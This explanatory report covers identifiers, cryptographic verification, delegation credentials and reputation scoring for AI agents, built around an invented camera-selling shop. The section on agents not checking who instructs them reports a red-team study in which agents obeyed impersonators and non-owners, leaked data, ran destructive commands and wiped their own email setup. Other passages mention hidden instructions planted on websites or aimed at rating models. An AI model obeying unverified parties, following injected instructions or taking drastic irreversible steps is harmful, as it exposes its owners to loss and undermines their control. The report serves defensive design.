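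An ID can also link to records at several levels. Chan and colleagues list options that include incidents involving one instance, one user, or all versions of a system. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can lead to maintenance records for the plane's systems and their parts. The missing camera could appear on Shop 17's record as a failed delivery and on Harbour Agents' record as a bad update. But someone has to establish the cause first, and the operator holds many of the logs. Harbour Agents admitted its mistake, but a less honest company could have blamed the owner or the model.

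### Why anyone would adopt an ID

An honest seller gains little from an ID that no buyer checks, and buyers have little reason to check IDs until sellers have them. Most proposals therefore rely on pressure from businesses and governments that agents can't easily avoid.

Online services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without an ID. Large companies could refuse to deal with such agents, and a user's assistant could warn about them. Chan and colleagues compare this to the adoption of HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browser makers and search engines promoted it.

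Payment services may have the most leverage over agents, since an agent that can't pay or receive money can't trade. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents might have to show an ID and give further information to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. In a low-risk deal, the other party could ignore the ID or just confirm that one exists. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

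Disclosure laws may help too. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act concerns telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could help meet that duty. However, someone who knows that the seller is an AI may still not know which AI it is.

Agents could get around ID requirements by using ordinary websites as a human would. Services could try to detect these agents, but they can't demand IDs from all automated visitors, because traditional software doesn't have them. Large platforms may also benefit from refusing to recognise each other's IDs. A restaurant can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google, and an agent developer could similarly keep its reputation system closed to favour its own agents.

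### What an ID costs its users

If important services require IDs, people who run their own agents may have to switch to an approved company's agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that such an agent might not work well in the user's language. It suggests open-source tools for adding identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites automatically. It also suggests requiring identifiers only for higher-risk services, and perhaps for business uses before personal ones. Chan and colleagues would still let agents without an ID use services, but would limit their requests.

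IDs that include information about users could also lead to unfair exclusion. Chan and colleagues warn that a service might turn users away for having a trait correlated with fraud, even if they have done nothing wrong. As a remedy, they suggest only more research into what an ID should include.

An ID can also make an agent easier to attack. If records of the agent's activity leak, attackers could identify valuable targets and the websites they visit, then plant hidden instructions on those sites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open how to prevent such targeting. Someone could also steal an ID and leave its owner with the blame, so Chan and colleagues say investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

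An agent's ID may reveal private information about its user. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) notes that browsing records might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could show that this person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, has a limited budget and is going to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. She worries that services could use identifiers, or the information they exchange to establish trust, to link a person's activities across different parts of their life. She also points out that a service can verify an agent's authority to act without knowing who granted it, and that some purposes may not require identifying the agent.

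Hadfield and colleagues propose identifiers that work like licence plates. To protect users, these would be pseudonymous and "pairwise", which usually means that an agent has a separate identifier for each relationship. Two buyers would then know Shop 17 by different names, so they couldn't easily link its activities, but they couldn't combine their complaints either. The registry could combine the complaints by publishing one incident count for the agent, but it would have to know about the agent's dealings with both buyers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral third party that discloses it only through legal process after an agent has caused harm. Incident counts would have to be an exception, since buyers need to see them before they pay.

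## How an agent's identity is verified

Before a buyer's agent sends Shop 17 $200, it needs to check the ID the seller's agent presented. The seller might have copied the ID from another shop, might lack the owner's permission to trade, or might be running different software from the version the auditor tested. Each problem needs its own check, since an agent can pass one and fail another.

Most of the checks rely on digital signatures. An agent has a private key, which its operator keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. Only the private key can produce signatures that match the public key. The buyer's agent therefore sends the seller a new random message to sign, and an impostor who has copied only the seller's ID can't produce a matching signature.

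### Linking a name to a key

The buyer still has to know which public key belongs to Shop 17. The Agent Name Service (ANS) links keys to internet domain names. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Suppose Harbour Agents, the company that runs Shop 17's agent, registers version 2.1.0 of the agent at the domain shop17.example.

1. Harbour Agents sends a registration authority the domain, the version number, an address where others can reach the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. It never hands over the private keys.
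2. The registration authority asks Harbour Agents to put a particular value in the domain's public records or on its website, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which stays the same when the software changes. The other is an identity certificate for version 2.1.0 at that domain, so each new version needs a new one.
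4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them.
5. Harbour Agents installs the certificates and adds a pointer to the log entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.

When the buyer's agent connects, it chooses how much to check. "Bronze" is the ordinary web certificate check. For "Silver", the agent also compares the certificate's fingerprint with one in the domain's signed DNS records. For "Gold", it also confirms that the registration is in the log. The tiers describe what a particular buyer checked, so a seller can't truthfully advertise itself as a Gold agent. Software may combine the checks differently. The verification library *ans-verify 0.1.5* always checks the log but makes the DNS fingerprint optional, and it accepts versions that their operators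 have marked as deprecated.

The log is easy to check because its operator combines all the entries into one short code, the root hash, and signs it. Changing any entry would change the root hash. In a log of a billion entries, the buyer needs only about 30 other hashes to recompute the root and confirm that Shop 17's registration is there. If a dispute arises later, the log shows which version Harbour Agents had declared on the day of the sale. The registration authority and the log operator could still forge entries together. Courtney and colleagues propose making this harder by publishing the root hash on an independent ledger and letting different organisations run the two services.

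Even a Gold check proves only that the seller holds the keys registered for a domain. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, a payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and an attacker sets up a look-alike domain with a valid web certificate. The attacker could register that domain with ANS too, because the minimum registration requires no proof of legal identity. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority also validated the legal entity behind the agent. In the new version, companies can choose whether to add evidence of their legal identity, such as a standard legal-entity code.

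A rating service can attach an agent's reputation to its domain name, keeping one record for shop17.example through every software update. But anyone who bought the domain could then inherit that reputation. The registration authority therefore repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version, and must revoke the old registration if it finds that someone else has taken control of the domain.

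Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) require neither a domain nor a registration authority. Software generates a pair of keys and derives the identifier from the public key. The identifier leads to a document, often anchored on a blockchain, that lists the agent's public keys and addresses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) favours DIDs because people can copy and retire agents within moments, on platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. Blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 also avoid a central registrar.

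A buyer checks a DID with the same signed message. A valid signature proves that the key holder is the same one as last time, which is enough to build a record, but it doesn't reveal who that is. An ANS registration can also include a DID as evidence of who operates the agent.

### Linking an agent to its principal

An agent with the correct key may still not be authorized to spend anyone's money. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, from the Agent Name Service (ANS) project, states that ANS establishes identity and applications decide what each agent may do.

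In authenticated delegation, the principal signs a statement of what the agent may do, and the agent shows it to anyone who needs to check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building this on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people log in to one service with an account from another and give apps limited access to their data.

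The statement can take the form of a verifiable credential, a digital claim that its issuer has signed so that others can detect changes. Suppose Maya wants a camera, and her purchasing agent leaves payments to a sub-agent. The chain of credentials might look like this:

| Issuer | Recipient | What the credential states | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's bank | Maya | This key belongs to Maya | Next year |
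| Maya | Purchasing agent | May buy one used camera for up to $250 | 31 October |
| Purchasing agent | Payment sub-agent | May pay Shop 17 $200, once | Ten minutes from now |

The payment service checks the signatures and expiry dates, and whether any issuer has revoked a credential. It also checks that each recipient issued the next credential in the chain and that the sub-agent's permission fits within the purchasing agent's. Finally, it requires the sub-agent to sign a new message, in case someone has stolen copies of the credentials. Passing these checks shows that Maya's key authorised the payment, but not that the camera is worth $200 or that Maya would have chosen it.

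Permissions that are each valid can also exceed a limit when combined. If the purchasing agent authorises two sub-agents to spend $200 each, both credentials fit within Maya's limit of $250, but together they allow $400 of spending, so someone has to keep a running total of the payments.

Ramil and colleagues would enforce permissions with a smart-contract wallet, a program on a blockchain that controls the agent's funds. Before each action, the wallet would check that the person owns the agent, has granted this permission and hasn't revoked it, and that the permission is in force at that time. In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. The four checks don't include the total traded, so if the limit applied to each trade, the agent could make many trades of that size. The model also covers only permissions that humans give to agents, so it would need another rule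 for a sub-agent like Maya's.

Revoking a permission also takes time. In the same example, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks (the batches in which a blockchain records transactions), or about 13 minutes. A revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks, so Alice has about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to notice a bad trade and stop it. Smaller trades have no waiting period. If she is too late, the record can prove that she owned the agent, but Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that it can't enforce compensation beyond money locked up in advance.

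When a company hosts an agent, as Harbour Agents does for Shop 17, buyers also need to know who authorised the company. An ANS registration can name both the company and the shop's owner, and the owner can issue a credential authorising the company to register the agent for her. Buyers can then confirm her consent without relying on the company's word.

### When agents don't check who is instructing them

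Agents face the same problem with the people who give them orders. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break a group of language-model agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. They had email accounts, a chat server and file storage, and could run commands on their own machines. Each had a human owner, but other people could also talk to it.

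Shapira and colleagues found that the agents were vulnerable to identity spoofing, in which someone poses as another person to gain that person's authority. The agents also obeyed non-owners who weren't necessarily impersonating the owner. Across the study, the consequences included leaks of sensitive information, destructive commands and the partial takeover of a system. The researchers warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Anyone can type a name into a profile, so an agent could instead check that a command was signed with the owner's key, which only the owner could do.

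In one case, a researcher gave an agent a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup and asked her to confirm. She did, and the agent lost access to its mail. She had never claimed to be the owner, so a signature check alone wouldn't have prevented this. The agent also needed a rule that only its owner could approve such a drastic step.

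We can't infer from these cases how often spoofing works, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that the weaknesses exist and didn't try to estimate failure rates. Their setup also departed from OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. Still, an agent that trades with strangers can't avoid messages from untrusted people.

### Linking an ID to the software that is running

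None of the checks so far would have stopped Shop 17 from selling the same camera twice. Harbour Agents had the right keys and the owner's permission, but it disabled the stock check a day after the auditor's test. ANS requires a new version number for every change to an agent's software or capabilities. If Harbour Agents had followed this rule, a buyer could have seen that the auditor had tested an older version.

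But the log proves only which version of the software the operator declared and when, and the operator can run a different version without disclosing it. The draft by Courtney and colleagues describes monitors that compare an agent's DNS records and published descriptions with the log, but it leaves checks on running software to future work. It therefore doesn't support the claim in Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* that ANS detects whether an agent's code has remained unchanged.

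Configuration binding is meant to close this gap. The simplest attempt is to publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. Ramil and colleagues use one in their "ABCD" framework of October 2026, whose letters stand for an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity based on DIDs, and delegation. The algorithmic fingerprint includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

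If the operator swapped the model, the new weights would have a different hash. However, a buyer can't compute that hash without the weights, which operators usually keep secret. Ramil and colleagues say the hash binds an agent's identity directly to its code, but they concede that nobody can recheck it while the agent is running. On its own, the hash records only which exact model the operator claimed to use.

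Hardware attestation would provide evidence of which program is running. Some processors have a protected area that computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The buyer's agent sends a random number for the chip to sign along with the hash, so that the seller can't reuse an old result. The agent then compares the signed hash with the hash of the version the auditor tested. If they match, a genuine chip has loaded that version, assuming the chip's maker is honest and the chip's design is secure.

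The attestation result covers only what runs in the hardware's protected area. If Shop 17's agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, that company would have to attest to the model separately. Ramil and colleagues leave hardware of this kind out of their framework so that the framework will work on more systems.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Harbour Agents could use one to prove that a reply came from the registered weights while keeping the weights secret. The buyer wouldn't have to trust a chip maker, but these proofs have required far more computing power than running the model. They also don't verify what the agent's other software did with the reply. Ramil and colleagues treat zero-knowledge proofs as an optional extra that an agent could use to show it met a performance standard without disclosing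 its trading data.

### How much of the agent to include

Whichever method they use, designers have to decide which changes create a new version of an agent. A hash of the weights alone would not have changed when Harbour Agents updated the software around the model. A hash of everything, including the agent's memory and current conversation, would change with every message. If each of the company's 40 shops received 25 messages an hour and every new version had to be registered, the company would need 1,000 registrations an hour, the entire capacity that Courtney and colleagues set as a target for a registration authority.

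A compromise is to hash the parts that only the operator can change, such as the model, the standing instructions, the tools and the spending limits. Separate hashes would let a buyer see, for example, that the tools had changed but the model hadn't. The operator could also store a signed copy of the agent's memory with each sale. Buyers wouldn't have to read it, but an investigator could later use it to find out what information the agent had when it made a promise.

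The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own standing instructions during a conversation, which changed their configuration without any action by the operator. If the hash covered those instructions, each edit would produce a new version, but if it left them out, someone could persuade the agent to behave differently and the hash would still match. An operator who wants a useful binding therefore has to stop the agent from editing some of its own files, which makes the agent less adaptable.

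Under ANS, even a one-line fix to an agent requires a new registration, with a new certificate and new DNS records. Courtney and colleagues describe a software kit that reduces this work to one command, because developers are unlikely to register small changes if each registration takes an hour.

### Detecting a change from behaviour

A buyer or platform that can't inspect an agent's software can still use behavioural fingerprinting, which compares the agent's current behaviour with its past or declared behaviour. In the ABCD framework, the measurements include response time, refusal rate, and benchmark scores. A large enough difference raises an alert.

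Ramil and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trading agent whose response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. They set the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert but one of 230 does not. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a reading of 220 milliseconds as suspicious because the agent had promised less than 200, so the same agent can pass or fail depending on the threshold used.

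Ramil and colleagues don't measure error rates, but their example gives enough numbers to estimate them roughly. If readings follow a bell curve with the same spread before and after a swap, an honest agent would set off a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. A swapped model that was 80 milliseconds slower would trigger an alert 99% of the time, but one 30 milliseconds slower would do so only 16% of the time.

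Because most agents are presumably honest, even a false alarm rate of 0.27% can make most alerts wrong. If a platform checked 10,000 agents, 10 of which had had their models swapped for ones that are 80 milliseconds slower, it would catch all or nearly all of the 10. It would also flag about 27 honest agents, so nearly three quarters of its alerts would be wrong. Measuring more traits would catch more kinds of swap but also cause more false alarms. With eight independent traits and the same tolerance for each, the platform would flag about 214 honest agents. Real error rates could be better or worse, because response times also depend on network traffic and rarely follow a bell curve.

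A few slow replies can look like a new model if the observation period is short, but a model swap can go unnoticed for weeks if the period is long. The response-time measure in the ABCD framework is the time within which an agent delivers 95% of its replies. If an operator swaps the model on the last day of a 30-day period, only about 3% of the replies come from the new model, and the measure may hardly change.

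An operator who knows what the platform measures can try to stay within the limits, for example by adding a delay to a faster model. Ramil and colleagues present a theorem that their monitor detects tampering, but it assumes that the tampering moves at least one measured trait beyond its tolerance. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how many real attacks would do that. The measurements can also be false if the agent's own software reports them, because a signature proves only where they came from.

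Fingerprints are also poor at telling similar agents apart. Harbour Agents' 40 shops share a configuration, so their response times and refusal rates would probably look alike. A fingerprint may reveal that one of them has changed, but only a key can show which one is making the sale. These measurements might not have caught the missing stock check either, because an agent can be just as quick and polite when the camera it is selling is out of stock.

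### Standards and working systems in late 2026

Developers can already use ANS. Agent Name Service offers a reference implementation and software kits in three programming languages, though it describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. GoDaddy, the domain registrar where the lead author of the current draft works, runs a searchable registry of agents, according to its *Discover Verified*. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June 2026 that it would take on ANS.

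Courtney and colleagues submitted the ANS draft as individuals in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on 15 October, and the IETF has neither endorsed it nor made it a standard. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) compares ANS with DNS-AID, another way to put agents in the DNS. DNS-AID includes an agent's capabilities in its domain name and stores connection details in the domain's records. The proposals differ in what they publish and in how many lookups a client needs. An agent's operator can publish both kinds of record, but clients need software that understands at least one of them.

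At the IETF's 127th meeting, participants were still discussing what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, describes a joint session of two working groups, one for OAuth and one for the identities of running software. The groups discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running instance of it, which matters when an agent creates a sub-agent and a service has to decide what it needs to know about each. Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing delegation and interactions between agents. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to set up a working group.

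China has gone further in issuing identifiers. Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) says the State Administration for Market Regulation is behind a national standard for connecting agents across platforms. The standard has seven parts, which include identity codes, identity management and ways for agents to find each other. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that officials at a conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents that serve key industries. The standard is only guidance.

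Estonia is concentrating on how people delegate tasks to agents. In June 2026, its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for an "AI personal identification code". According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), the government wanted people to be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a set amount. Some foreign newspapers thought the plan would give AI agents legal rights. Ilves (2026) argues in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation*, that it would only extend Estonia's existing system, which already lets people authorise others to act for them.

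By September, the initiative no longer included a personal code for agents, ERR News reported in *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. An agent would be able to act for someone in government portals, and that person would remain responsible for what it did.

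## How past behaviour is turned into a reputation

Once a buyer's agent has confirmed that it is dealing with Shop 17, it still has to estimate whether the shop will send the camera. The evidence is reports from earlier customers, which a reputation system weights and combines into a score. Systems that weight or combine the reports differently can produce very different scores from the same history.

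### A score from good and bad outcomes

The obvious score is the share of deals that went well, but this gives a perfect 100% to a seller who has made a single sale. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that allows for thin evidence:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula comes from the beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record so far. Before the first deal, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each success shifts the distribution towards higher rates, and each failure shifts it towards lower ones. The score is the distribution's average, which is also the estimated chance that the next deal will go well. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so one successful deal gives a score of 0.67, and seven good deals with one bad one give 0.8.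 A buyer could also submit a mixed report, such as half a success and half a failure for a camera that arrived late.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one success and one failure scores 0.5, and so does an agent with 100 of each. The standard deviation of the distribution is 0.22 for the first agent and 0.035 for the second, so a buyer knows far more about the second. A useful system therefore reports the amount of evidence as well as the score.

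### When the agent changes but its name doesn't

The formula also assumes that an agent's success rate never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. But an AI agent's success rate can change suddenly. Suppose an agent completes 90 deals successfully, its operator installs a cheaper model without announcing it, and the next 10 deals all fail. The agent's score is still 91/102, or 0.89, even though the new model has failed every deal.

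Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old reports. If each report loses 10% of its weight with every later interaction, the latest counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81. The 90 successes now count as 3.5 and the 10 failures as 6.5, so the score falls to 4.5/12, or about 0.37.

| History | All reports count equally | Reports lose 10% per later interaction |
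|---|---|---|
| 100 successes | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 successes, then 1 failure | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 90 successes, then 10 failures | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 90 successes, 10 failures, then 20 successes | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Forgetting throws away evidence. At this rate, the weights never add up to more than 10, so an agent with a thousand perfect deals scores no higher than 0.92, and one unlucky failure lowers its score as much as the first failure in a real decline would. Forgetting also helps cheats recover. An agent that fails its first ten deals needs 43 successes to reach 0.8 if all reports count equally, but only 16 if older reports fade.

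Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting the forgetting factor according to how quickly the agent is likely to change. For AI agents, a verified version number could be a better guide. A system could keep old reports at full weight until the version changes, then discount them all at once. This works only if the operator declares the change or a technical check on the running software detects it, so some gradual forgetting would still be useful.

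### Giving some reports more weight

Reports may also deserve different weights depending on how much was at stake. Suppose a seller delivers nine $10 lens caps but fails to deliver a $910 camera. Its score is 0.83 if each deal counts as one report, but 0.16 if each $100 of trade does. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this kind of weighting. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) found that only one of the research models it reviewed took transaction value into account.

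A reputation system can also weight each report by the rater's own reputation. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, one good report counts as 0.63 of a full report if the rater has received five good reports and no bad ones. It counts as 0.29 if the rater has received three of each, and as zero if the rater has no record.

A rater's reputation depends on other raters, whose reputations depend on others in turn. EigenTrust handles this circularity by solving for everyone's reputation at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake files as real ones (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*). *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) restates the method for social networks.

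For every other agent, each agent subtracts its number of bad experiences from its number of good ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its trust scores add up to one. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. A has had six more good experiences than bad with B and two more with C. B has had equally good experiences with A and C, while C has dealt only with A.

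| Rater | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

B and C each receive 0.75 in total. If all three raters count equally, the scores are 0.50 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The system then weights each rater by its score and recalculates, which gives 0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.25 for C. After more rounds, the scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.26 for C. B finishes ahead of C because all of B's trust came from A, the most trusted agent, whereas most of C's came from B. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

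The full version also gives a fixed share of trust to a few agents chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. This guarantees that the scores settle on stable values, and it limits the influence of groups that vouch only for each other. Kamvar and colleagues stress that the choice of these agents matters, because one bad agent among them could compromise the results.

EigenTrust ranks agents but doesn't estimate how reliable they are. B's score of 0.32 isn't a 32% chance of delivery, and three excellent agents could have the same scores as three mediocre ones. Because negative results become zero, a rater treats an agent that cheated it the same as one it has never met. The method also assumes that agents who provide good service give honest ratings. That may be reasonable for people sharing files, but an AI agent that sells cameras well may be a poor judge of a security audit.

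Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, combined several of these ideas for communities that could include both humans and AI agents. They weighted ratings by the rater's reputation and the amount of money involved, and allowed separate scores for different kinds of work. They switched to a logarithmic scale after trials on real networks gave a few members very high scores and the rest scores close to zero.

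### Cairn: a shared memory for agents

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn, a working system described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. An agent can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings run from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a written rubric describes the behaviour that earns each level. A rater that inspected something without using it can give its rating less weight. Raters can also explain their ratings and score seven qualities, including accuracy, safety and cost.

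Cairn starts with the beta formula, but reports lose half their weight every three days. It then pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If the remaining reports have a total weight of n, its confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the published score is c times the beta score plus (1 − c) times 0.5. One terrible rating therefore lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise it to 0.82. If no more arrive for nine days, the score falls to 0.56 and confidence to just below 0.3, the level at which Cairn stops recommending an agent.

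Because Cairn measures age in days, it suits some agents better than others. A shop that sells one camera a week would never reach a confidence of 0.3, even if every buyer gave it a perfect rating. For a fast agent, old results lose weight too slowly. If the 90 successes and 10 failures all happened within an hour, they would lose hardly any weight, and Cairn would still publish a score of 0.88.

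Chard and colleagues tested a slightly more cautious version of the scoring formula in simulations. Agents that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate ended with scores within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. Other agents behaved well at first and then always failed, and the system detected 95% of them before the simulation ended. The detected agents then received little work, their bad ratings faded, and other agents tried them again, so the system had to detect them again. The scores became unreliable once there were about as many dishonest raters as honest ones.

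Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. When they chose partners at random, or chose better-rated partners more often, the system detected nearly all the agents that always gave wrong answers. When they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and confidence level, detection fell to 0.07, from 1.00 or 0.94 under the other two methods, on a measure that accounts for both missed culprits and false alarms. Nobody was dealing with the suspects, so no new evidence replaced the old. Agents in a market that relies on reputation therefore have to keep testing those they distrust, preferably on jobs where failure does little harm.

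In a field study, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of these agents, 73% had an average rating above 0.65 and 10% had one below 0.35. The low scorers were mostly lazy or self-promoting, not malicious. The ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes and "karma" that agents earned on the platform. Median karma was 117 in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated group.

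A second model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85), though less so on comments of middling quality. But two models can make the same mistakes, and the study had no independent measure of which agents were trustworthy. The study shows that an AI judge can apply a rubric consistently and that popularity measures something different from the rubric. Because it rated comments rather than transactions, it doesn't show that an agent with a high score would deliver what it sold.

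### AgentReputation: separate records for separate work

Cairn's main score combines everything an agent has done. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) instead proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be bad at finding security holes. Each entry would also name the method used to verify the work. An expert's attempt to break a program is stronger evidence than an automated test, which is stronger evidence than a scan of the code.

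In an example from the AgentReputation paper, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50, at 88%, but it has also done 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85% of them successful. A single overall score would probably favour α. AgentReputation ignores the debugging jobs and finds only ten jobs on α's security card, all checked by automated scanners, so it prefers β and either rejects α or demands a larger deposit.

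This is a sensible way to choose an auditor, but Chishti and colleagues haven't built or tested the system, and the agents' records are invented. Their scheme ranks methods of verification without giving them numerical weights, so a buyer can't use it to tell whether 50 automated scans are worth more than two expert reviews. They list measuring the strength of verification as an open problem. Separate cards also leave less evidence on each. If an agent's 100 jobs fall into ten categories, each card holds ten jobs on average, and dividing those by type of verification leaves even fewer in each group. One remedy would be to give related work a little weight instead of ignoring it.

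The two designs could be combined, since Cairn already stores each report with tags for the task. Keeping the original reports also lets a platform recalculate every score if it finds a better formula.

### What human marketplaces show

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested how much buyers respond to a seller's record. An established dealer in vintage postcards, whose account had a net score above 2,000 and just one negative rating, opened seven new accounts. He sold 198 matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his usual account and the other to a new one. The same person packed and shipped everything, so buyers who paid more to the established account were paying for its record, not for better service.

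Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more when the dealer sold under his established name. He sold 63% of his lots under that name and 56% under the new ones. The evidence for a premium is fairly weak, since it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.044) and the 95% interval just includes zero. It also comes from one dealer whose lots typically started at about $10, and a buyer might care more about reputation when spending $200 on a camera.

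In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, with comments that the postcards were not as described. To their surprise, this made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay, although a test with 35 pairs could easily miss a modest effect. Buyers may have been wrong to ignore the warnings. In older eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier complaint.

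Buyers may also overlook information that a platform makes hard to find. At the time of the experiment, eBay displayed a score equal to positive ratings minus negative ones, so a busy seller with many complaints could score higher than a small one with none. Resnick and colleagues describe another study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected sales only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

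Scores can also become less informative over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated that in one marketplace, at least 35% to 45% of the rise came from raters lowering their standards, not from better service. Raters don't want to hurt the person they are rating, so they give an above-average score. As the average rises, scores that used to be respectable become harmful, and later raters have to give even higher ones. Raters were candid when the marketplace kept their feedback private, but ratings began to inflate once it made that feedback public.

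Airbnb's ratings are also overwhelmingly positive, as Filippas and colleagues show in a slide presentation, citing Zervas, Proserpio and Byers. Such high ratings make it hard to tell a good host from an excellent one. They don't prove inflation on their own, because satisfied guests would also give high ratings.

Ratings can still be informative when nearly all of them are positive. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. This result depends on the model, and on the seller remaining the same type for all 25 transactions. An AI agent could complete that many in a minute, but its operator could soon replace it with an agent that might be of a different type.

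### Who should do the rating?

A human client knows best whether a purchase was satisfactory, and can notice problems that no rubric mentions. But people often don't bother to leave feedback. In the data that Resnick and colleagues cite, about half of eBay's buyers left feedback, and they gave sellers negative ratings only 1% of the time. People may also rate someone to return a favour or take revenge. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) points to the high correlation between the ratings that eBay's buyers and sellers gave each other.

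An AI client can easily rate every deal. In Cairn, software written by Chard and colleagues monitors an agent's tool calls and asks a small model to rate them. AI clients are presumably less subject to social pressure than people, though their operators may still want good ratings in return. The larger problem is that an AI client can't check some outcomes. It can tell whether a database answered a query, but not whether a camera lens is scratched. In the simulated BazaarBench market, buying agents confirmed many deals in which the seller didn't have the goods, and their ratings would have been just as mistaken. If clients notice only 60% of failures, an agent that fails in 20 of 100 deals scores 0.87 instead of 0.79. The output being rated could also contain hidden instructions to the rating model, so Cairn's rubric gives any such attempt a zero.

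Independent checkers can use better methods and have no stake in the deal, but they cost more, and even experts disagree with one another. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning checkers at random, so that agents can't pick friendly ones, and tracking how reliable each checker is. Checking every $200 sale would probably cost too much, but a platform could let clients rate all deals and send a random sample to a checker. If the checker found twice as many failures as the clients reported, the platform could correct its scores for the underreporting.

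### Agents without a history

An agent with no record scores 0.5 under the beta formula, the same as one that has failed in 500 of 1,000 deals. Cairn distinguishes them by showing a confidence of zero for the agent with no record. But a buyer who must decide now still needs an estimate, and 0.5 is probably a bad one. If 95% of new sellers in a market deliver, the best guess for an unknown seller is closer to 0.95.

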